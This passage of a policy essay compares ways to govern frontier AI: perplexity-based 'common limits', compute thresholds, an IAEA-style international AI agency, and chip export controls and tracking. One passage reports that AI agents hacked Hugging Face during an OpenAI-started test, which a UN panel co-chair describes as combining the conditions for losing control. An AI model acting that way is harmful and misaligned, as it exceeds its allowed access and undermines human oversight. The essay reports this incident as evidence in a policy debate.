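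OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes text that the model has never seen and records the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n
- perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

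On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for using perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin observes that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

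A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it would not become outdated in the way the table shows. When a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same chips, the perplexity score improves. For this reason, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called perplexity much better than compute alone.

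Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning; developers can shift the number by changing how they train models or format the test; and a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

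Kaplan's figures support the first point well. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much worse index score (137 against 149). OpenAI's own graph has the same pattern. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

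Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and the score look better. Testers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

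An outsider cannot estimate perplexity from satellite images or chip sales, because measuring it requires running the model with the developer's permission. An international body would therefore probably still need to use compute to decide where to look, even if it then used perplexity or capability tests to decide what a developer could do next.

### Legal objections

The stricter steps in Belfield's sequence raise questions of privacy and trade secrets. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking, how they would protect what they learned, and whether a government may demand the information at all. They cite a 2016 case in which the FBI wanted Apple's help getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the case, so the legal question stayed open. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that monitoring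 software on chips should collect very little, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and never the training data.

American companies also face a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. OpenAI's blueprint proposes writing the common core of the state laws into federal law and then overriding the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state laws years before the federal system is ready. Abroad, France's AI Commission objected that the 2023 US executive order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development outside the United States. An international body that simply adopted an American threshold would probably face the same objection.

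### Who bears the cost

Nearly all start-ups, university groups and businesses that build on other companies' models fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In New York, a developer above the threshold but with less than $500 million in revenue need not register or publish a safety framework, though it must publish model reports and report critical incidents. 張 notes that New York's law exempts accredited universities. The state is also putting $55 million of taxpayers' money into a new research centre that will help to review companies' safety frameworks.

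Disclosure is cheap for the largest companies. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. The fines are also small, since the $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin.

Licensing would cost more, mainly through delay. If a billion dollars' worth of chips loses its value over four years, a month of waiting costs about $20 million, unless the developer can use the chips for something else. A rich company can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up about to train its first frontier model. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at this stage of a start-up's growth, and Axios reports fears that such rules would entrench the companies now asking for them. Public funding for tests, or firm deadlines for decisions, could reduce the disadvantage to start-ups.

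Small developers stay exempt only while regulators limit their oversight to the frontier. To keep covering the capability in the example, regulators would have to license training runs on 360 chips by the fourth year, and many universities and start-ups could afford runs of that size.

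## An international agency that inspects and shares benefits (2024)

Through a national law, a government can learn what companies at home are doing, but little about training runs abroad. The certifying body proposed in 2023 would fill that gap by auditing other countries' regulators. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would go further and send its own inspectors to companies and data centres. It would also help states that lack frontier AI benefit from the technology, which would give them a reason to join.

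The comparison became popular in May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or compute should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before countries made them law, and models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency would focus on existential risk, and its tasks did not include sharing benefits.

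António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters the following month that he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body that would both reduce risks and help countries benefit from AI. He also said that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already public, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

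Belfield complains that critics attacked the idea before anyone had worked it out in detail. He wrote his own version in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.

### How the nuclear agency works

The IAEA grew out of a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower and began work in 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that states do not use its help for military ends. The rules and checks that serve the second aim, called safeguards, at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 then committed states without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. The agency settled on a model agreement for these checks, INFCIRC/153, in the early 1970s, at least 13 years after its founding.

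Much of the work is bookkeeping. A state reports the type, quantity, form and location of the nuclear material at each facility. Inspectors count, weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. They then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement errors make small discrepancies normal, but a large one may mean someone has diverted material. The IAEA judges discrepancies against roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much fresh material within about a month.

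*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools. The agency's analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and with other evidence, such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. A database gathers public material twice a day, and analysts check each item by hand. About once a year, they draw a conclusion about each state. Krawec attributes the system's success to this cross-checking, because a false declaration has to match several independent records to go undetected.

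### The agency's record

Iraq exposed the weakness of checking mainly what states declare. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their activities and open more places to inspectors, though governments can still decline to sign it.

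In North Korea the inspectors did catch the deception. Their samples in 1992 suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused them access to two waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran hid an enrichment plant until an exile group revealed it in 2002, and sanctions began in 2006. In June 2025, the day after the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

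The IAEA is thus good at accounting for declared material but worse at finding what a state hides. It also depends on governments to act on what it finds. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The agency deserves some of the credit, but so do American security guarantees, and many governments never wanted a bomb.

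### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield gives his International AI Agency (IAIA) the same double task of promoting frontier AI and spreading its benefits while making sure that developers build and release it safely. Its standards would cover acceptable levels of risk, safety cases, tests after training and protection against theft. Its staff would check whether companies and data centres met those standards, at first remotely and later in person. He places it on a spectrum with the certifying body, but his agency would examine projects rather than jurisdictions.

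The IAIA would develop gradually out of the national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries set up to test models. Belfield describes five phases, which have advanced unevenly:

| Phase | Belfield's plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluations | Institutes test the next generation of models during 2025 | Under way, though much of the testing is voluntary |
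| 2. Network of institutes | Members share data, staff and methods | The network exists and has run joint tests |
| 3. Safeguards | States agree on risk thresholds and standards at AI summits | No binding common standards |
| 4. Monitoring | An outside body checks companies against their promises and trials remote monitoring | No international monitor |
| 5. Inspections | Auditors visit the largest data centres | No international inspections |

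The first two phases have gone best. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. That November, the international network held its first meeting, with ten members including Kenya but not China. Members have since tested the same models in parallel to see whether their results agree. An inspectorate would need to know this before accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

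But the institutes have moved away from the role Belfield had in mind. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the end of that year the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members of a measurement network can agree on how to run a test, but another body must decide what happens to a model that fails.

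The summits were supposed to make that decision. At Seoul in 2024, governments planned to work out which risks would be severe enough to need a response, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit of February 2025, but they did not agree on common thresholds in Paris. Belfield also wanted a permanent secretariat to follow up on promises between summits, because each host government was supplying its own. In November 2026 Guterres was still asking for what amounts to phase 3. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

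Phase 4 could begin with checks on whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and whether its security matched what that policy required. Belfield expected this to take little work because big new models appeared only every one to two years. That assumption now looks outdated, since developers make much of their progress through further training and release updates within months. For phase 5, he suggests visiting only the largest clusters and opening randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. This would limit what inspectors learned about a company's methods. He has reason to be careful, because American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets.

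### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Belfield answers three objections: that states do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found versions of all three, along with worries about the speed of AI development and the role of private companies.

Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests will supply the missing evidence of danger. Evidence has since accumulated. The UN now has a scientific panel of 40 experts, according to UN India, and in June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Between May and July, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, during a test that OpenAI had started. Global Issues'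 *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that a real system had combined the three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

This makes the danger harder to dismiss, but it may not produce an agency. After Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, yet the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. States can agree about a risk and still disagree about who should hold the technology, and Belfield's reply addresses only agreement about the risk.

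His answer on software is better, since training still needs bulky hardware that inspectors could watch much as they watch uranium enrichment. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if it focused on chips. However, monitoring hardware does not work for models that already exist. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

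Even in a data centre, inspectors would learn less from counting chips than they do from counting material in a nuclear plant. Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. Inspectors should find 115,000. If they find only 111,000, the missing 4,000 could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% of rated speed, five times the EU's threshold. Inspectors using the IAEA's method would catch this. But if the company used all 115,000 chips for a forbidden training run, the count would still match the records, because the chips would not have to leave their racks in the way that plutonium has to leave the civilian stock to become a bomb. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips had been computing.

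They would also need to know it quickly. A company with as much compute as OpenAI could in principle finish a 10^26 FLOP training run within two days, so a yearly assessment like the IAEA's would come far too late.

A public database of AI news, papers and hardware shipments seems the best place to start. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates wider voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. She considers a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, the closest match to nuclear bookkeeping, hardly feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand one. The obstacle is political, since companies already know what hardware they own.

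Belfield says that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring. Quartz, writing about OpenAI's proposal, found little reassurance in the agency's mixed record. Both descriptions are fair, but they leave out the most awkward difference between the IAEA and an AI agency. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT choose which of their civilian sites to open, and the agency has never had to stop the United States or Russia from building warheads. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all, because most of the compute is there, and the IAEA's successes are little evidence of whether it could.

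Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told a Russian news agency in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of "AI governance", because it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone manage it all together. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that he preferred common criteria and work with the leading companies to secure "certain minimum guarantees", which he compared to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. His approach resembles the early phases of Belfield's plan but leaves out the inspections that come at the end.

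Time may be the hardest problem. Belfield finds the IAEA's slow growth encouraging, since its safeguards began narrow and became extensive, and it had 178 members by 2024. But the IAEA still needed to inspect reactors in 1971, just as it had in 1957, whereas algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability. An AI agency that took 13 years to agree on inspections would by then have to look for smaller collections of chips. It would have to copy the IAEA's methods while working several times faster.

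### Sharing the benefits

Most governments have no frontier developers to inspect, so they would join mainly for the benefits. By Epoch AI's estimates, countries other than the United States and China account for only about 18% of AI compute, and that share includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. An agency could offer the remaining countries compute, access to models, training or money.

Compute gives a country the most freedom. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of GPUs so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted countries to be able to build, test and use AI on their own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could use a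 regional pool to train models for local languages or run existing ones for hospitals and schools. The pool would also need cheap electricity, engineers and new chips every few years, so a donor who paid only for the first batch would leave the region with ageing hardware.

Access to models costs less and reaches people sooner. A company can let users in poorer countries send questions to a model on its own servers, free or at a discount. It can watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A recipient country may see this control as a weakness, because the company or its government could also cut off the service in a political dispute. Handing over the model's weights would remove this dependence, but nobody could take them back, and the recipient could strip out the safeguards.

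Training people is the safest option and probably the slowest. Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that governments had a huge skills gap in AI, and a new UN body could make its experts available to them. Teaching regulators to test models would help with both inspection and benefit-sharing, since a country that can evaluate models can choose better products and notice dangerous ones. Some trainees would leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

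Money is the most flexible benefit to share but the hardest to raise. Belfield records two ideas from France's AI Commission, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. At the H100's release price, €500 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips if none of it went to buildings or electricity. On Stanford HAI's count, 1% of the world's AI capacity would be 171,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a serious international programme. The owners of that capacity are mostly American companies, and Belfield does not explain how to get them to contribute.

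IAEA members must contribute to the regular budget, which pays for most of the inspections, but contributions to the main fund for technical help to poorer countries are voluntary. Without a firm rule, an AI agency could likewise end up with reliable funding for inspections but not for benefits, and poorer members would have good reason to feel cheated. A compulsory fee on large chip purchases would be steadier than voluntary contributions, though it would need the consent of the governments whose companies paid it.

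It is unclear whether sharing benefits would lead states to comply. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The freeze collapsed after eight years, when Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and nobody finished the reactors. Iran accepted tight limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it complied. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In both cases a specific reward secured restraint that inspectors could check, for as long as both sides kept to the deal. The effect of general promises of help with peaceful technology is harder to judge, because most states that received such help did not want a bomb anyway.

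The countries that most need compute are not the ones most likely to build dangerous AI. Regional GPU pools might persuade many governments to join the IAIA, and their membership would make it more legitimate. But the pools would not change the calculations of the United States or China, which already have plenty of chips.

Sharing can also spread the danger. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A GPU pool could be misused in a similar way. A thousand H100s, which cost $34 million at release, could run at 40% of their rated speed for a year and train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the chips in a data centre it runs and renting out time on them, or by reserving the pool for inference. Either restriction would leave the recipient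 less free to use AI "on its own terms".

The double task also creates a conflict inside the agency, because officials whose job is to promote a technology may be slow to report that it is dangerous. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Separate departments with separate budgets would help. If the agency dropped promotion altogether, it would probably lose most of its members.

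### With China or without it

Belfield sees an advantage in bringing every frontier developer's home state into one agency, because no member could then gain by cutting corners on safety. He doubts this will happen because relations between Washington and Beijing are poor, China objects to US chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear that Chinese inspectors would spy on them. He therefore expects an agency of US allies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the opposite approach, a 2025 proposal by Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to a UN-convened agency by 2028.

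An allied agency would be easier to set up, because its members already share intelligence and make up most of the institutes' network. But it would leave out China, the country whose progress American companies and officials most often cite as a reason to hurry. Belfield himself warns that democratic allies should not be held back by rules that others ignore, and the agency would face that objection for as long as China was excluded. Countries outside the alliance might also see the agency as a way for Washington to supervise everyone else's AI.

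Nuclear history offers some support for including a rival. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, even though it resisted inspections on its own soil for decades. The arms agreements of the early 1970s had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. The superpowers began inspecting each other's missile sites only after a 1987 treaty, and they did so without the IAEA. Joint work on safety was possible earlier, but Hatz describes research on nuclear cooperation which found that sharing more complex safety technologies required more trust, because it could expose secrets.

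This suggests splitting the agency's work. China could take part in standards, incident reports and tests of public models, which reveal little, while inspections could start among allies. The AI summits already had two tracks in 2024, a large one with China and a smaller one without it. The allied inspectors would gain experience, but they would learn nothing about Chinese data centres. Belfield would rely on the advanced chips that only the United States and its allies can supply to give outsiders a reason to accept inspections.

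## An agreement that withholds chips (2024)

Since October 2022, the United States has limited exports of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them, with China as the main target. Belfield sees these controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime, meaning rules that keep a dangerous capability or its ingredients from spreading to more states. He would turn them into a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safety rules.

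### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States acted largely alone at first, and allies joined later. It has also changed its policy more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences worldwide. Four months later, after industry and allied governments had protested, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, exporters then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

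A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

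The rule defines "a large amount" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. In a year at 40% of their rated speed, these chips could perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will not have its full effect until February 2027.

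The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Congress may go further. In early December its leaders were preparing to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had come out in favour of them for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what each would do:

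- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips are or monitor customers' inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

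### Belfield's terms

The central rule of the Secure Chips Agreement comes from Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Belfield's version would cover large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, and his proposed IAIA would check compliance. A buyer's government would have to adopt the agency's safeguards and keep track of its chips. If it failed to do so, members would stop selling to that country, but they could reassess once it complied.

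Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to sign at first. Belfield expects them all to worry about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers by not imposing the safety rules that apply elsewhere, much as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. A developer could train a dangerous model in a haven and release it to the world, while countries with stricter rules lost business. A haven would probably have no chip industry of its own, so the chip-producing countries could close it down by refusing to supply it.

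Withholding chips works less well if the haven helps produce them. US federal rules on frontier AI are mostly voluntary, so an agency that insisted on binding ones might have to find the United States non-compliant. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but both rely on American protection, and it is hard to imagine either doing so.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. The first is a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Each chip would have a unique ID, and companies would report every transfer. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover most chips when they are new, but smugglers are more likely to get chips from resellers and small cloud companies.

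The second phase deals with this by establishing a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at each moment. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is accountable. Auditors would make random visits to check the register. Suppose a company has received 10,000 chips and secretly sold a tenth of them. An auditor who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30). If the company has sold only one in a hundred, the auditor has to check about 300 for about the same chance. Since a frontier training run needs many chips, Belfield thinks random audits would probably catch anyone diverting enough for one. Smugglers who took a few chips from each of many companies would be harder to catch.

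In the third phase, members would require security features on the chips themselves, such as location checks. These come later because engineers are still developing them and would then have to build them into new generations of chips. Members would not refuse chips to states outside the IAIA until the fourth phase.

The United States has worked in almost the opposite order, first refusing chips to China and only now turning to tracking them. The Chip Security Act would allow inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In private, Nvidia's representatives told one of the bill's sponsors that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*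 (2026). Nvidia has since said that specialised AI cloud companies abroad must install its own tracking software, which US officials can use for audits. This is a step towards a registry, but the seller owns the system and answers to one government. Other states would want access to the records before they accepted a penalty based on them.

### Why chips go out of date and why it matters

Belfield argues that stockpiling, a government's usual preparation for sanctions, does not work for AI chips because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months. Plutonium, by contrast, remains usable in weapons for decades.

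A stockpile of chips would quickly lose its importance. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a country that holds 10% of it and can buy no more will have 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. Such a country would soon be unable to compete at the frontier, and it would know this in advance. Members of the agreement could bring this about by ending sales to the country, without taking away any chips it already had.

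But the old chips would still work, and better algorithms would make them more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could do work that would once have required 27 times as many, provided that the country's engineers kept up with the advances. Withholding chips therefore puts much more pressure on a state that wants to lead the AI industry than on one that wants a particular dangerous capability and can wait for it.

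### How much leverage do chips give?

Chip smuggling no longer looks small, although Belfield wrote in September 2024 that it was by most assessments. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. Even its low estimate is twice what a training run like Grok 4's would need for 100 days, although no single Chinese developer has all these chips. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators were looking into diverted chips and that the Commerce Department had placed restrictions on seven Asian firms.

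Renting abroad let Chinese companies use advanced chips without smuggling them. *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A registry of owners and locations would list those chips as Malaysian but would not show the Chinese user. Belfield also suggests that members share some information about large cloud jobs. Judging by the Speedmatrix case, sharing this information seems at least as important as the registry.

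China's own chip production is the best evidence for Belfield's view. He expected China to need years, if not decades, to replace foreign chips, and Epoch AI's low forecasts for Huawei's output fit this. So the supplying countries still have leverage, but they have used it carelessly.

It is harder to say how much difference the chips make to Chinese AI. The developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, says that it came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little compute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of violating chip controls by acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also said that the company had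 copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Huang disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. If Kratsios is right, K3 is mainly evidence of poor enforcement, but if he is wrong, it shows that a good team can get close to the frontier without many of the best chips.

Moonshot seems to think that chips matter. Anonymous sources familiar with the company told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad. This forecast is untested because the complete cut-off has not happened. Moonshot's rival Z.AI is behind schedule with a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The remote-access rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model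 that it says matches others three or four times the size.

This evidence points to a delay of months for a large country with good engineers and some chips of its own, though a few more years of data would make my reading stronger. A small country that imports all its chips would have far more to lose. Most potential compute havens are probably small importers, so the agreement should work better against them than the American controls have worked against China.

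### Chip security without an agency

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want to treat AI chips like enriched uranium, but without a new agency. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts. The first is deterrence. If one great power seems about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals can threaten to sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. The second is non-proliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. The third is competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home.

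"Compute security" belongs to the second part. A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal so that it could not be resold. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose using software updates to add location checks and other limits to existing chips, which would be quicker than waiting for Belfield's third phase.

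Existing export-control offices could do most of this and could start soon. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold back AI development, because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They hope instead that each power will guard its own chips out of self-interest. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they think it could similarly encourage China to keep its chips from rogue actors.

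| | US controls in 2026 | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | China | States without approved safety rules | Terrorists and pariah states |
| Who judges the buyer | US government | International agency | Each government |
| What gives access | A licence | Compliance with safeguards | A licence and a clean record |

The narrower target makes agreement easier, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have powerful AI. But tracking chips is a weak defence against terrorists, who are unlikely to train a frontier model and may need only a few dozen chips to run one they have stolen or downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add measures to protect model weights and prevent misuse of public systems. Their plan also does not address careless developers in respectable countries, which is the problem Belfield's agency is meant to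 solve.

Under the proposal, China would guard its chips as a partner, yet the example given of smuggling is a company in Singapore that sends chips to China. Beijing may not be eager to help enforce a system that also treats it as a suspected destination for smuggled chips.

### Haves and have-nots

Critics have long said that the NPT divides the world unfairly. It accepts the nuclear weapons of the five states that had tested them before 1967 and bans them for every other member. In return, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament. Many feel that the five have not kept that promise.

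Belfield admits that his agreement could face the same complaint. It is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because a state's position would depend on what it does now and could change. But the chip producers promise nothing comparable to disarmament, which is less fair. They would write the rules and go on building frontier AI, while importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have to pass an inspection to buy the hardware. An importer could become compliant but could hardly become a producer, because the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

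Belfield responds to the charge that the agreement would antagonise China by arguing that the existing controls are worse. They cut off access whatever China does, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access. But by late 2026 Washington was allowing sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China case by case, and Nash reports that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. China therefore does not face a complete ban, but it also has no condition it can meet to regain full access. Belfield's main point, that a rule that rewards safer behaviour is better than one that does not, still holds.

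China might not believe the offer. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason for the November rule and also mentions promoting American technology around the world. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, want loopholes closed so that the United States can win the AI race. Passing a safety inspection would not make China less of a competitor, so it would not remove these reasons for refusing it chips. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing already calls the bills in Congress a threat to global supply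 chains. China has also seen the United States leave the Iran deal although Iran was complying.

Belfield's precedents include CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. It resembles the present controls more than the NPT does. CoCom was meant to keep a rival behind, and it closed in 1994, after the rivalry had ended.

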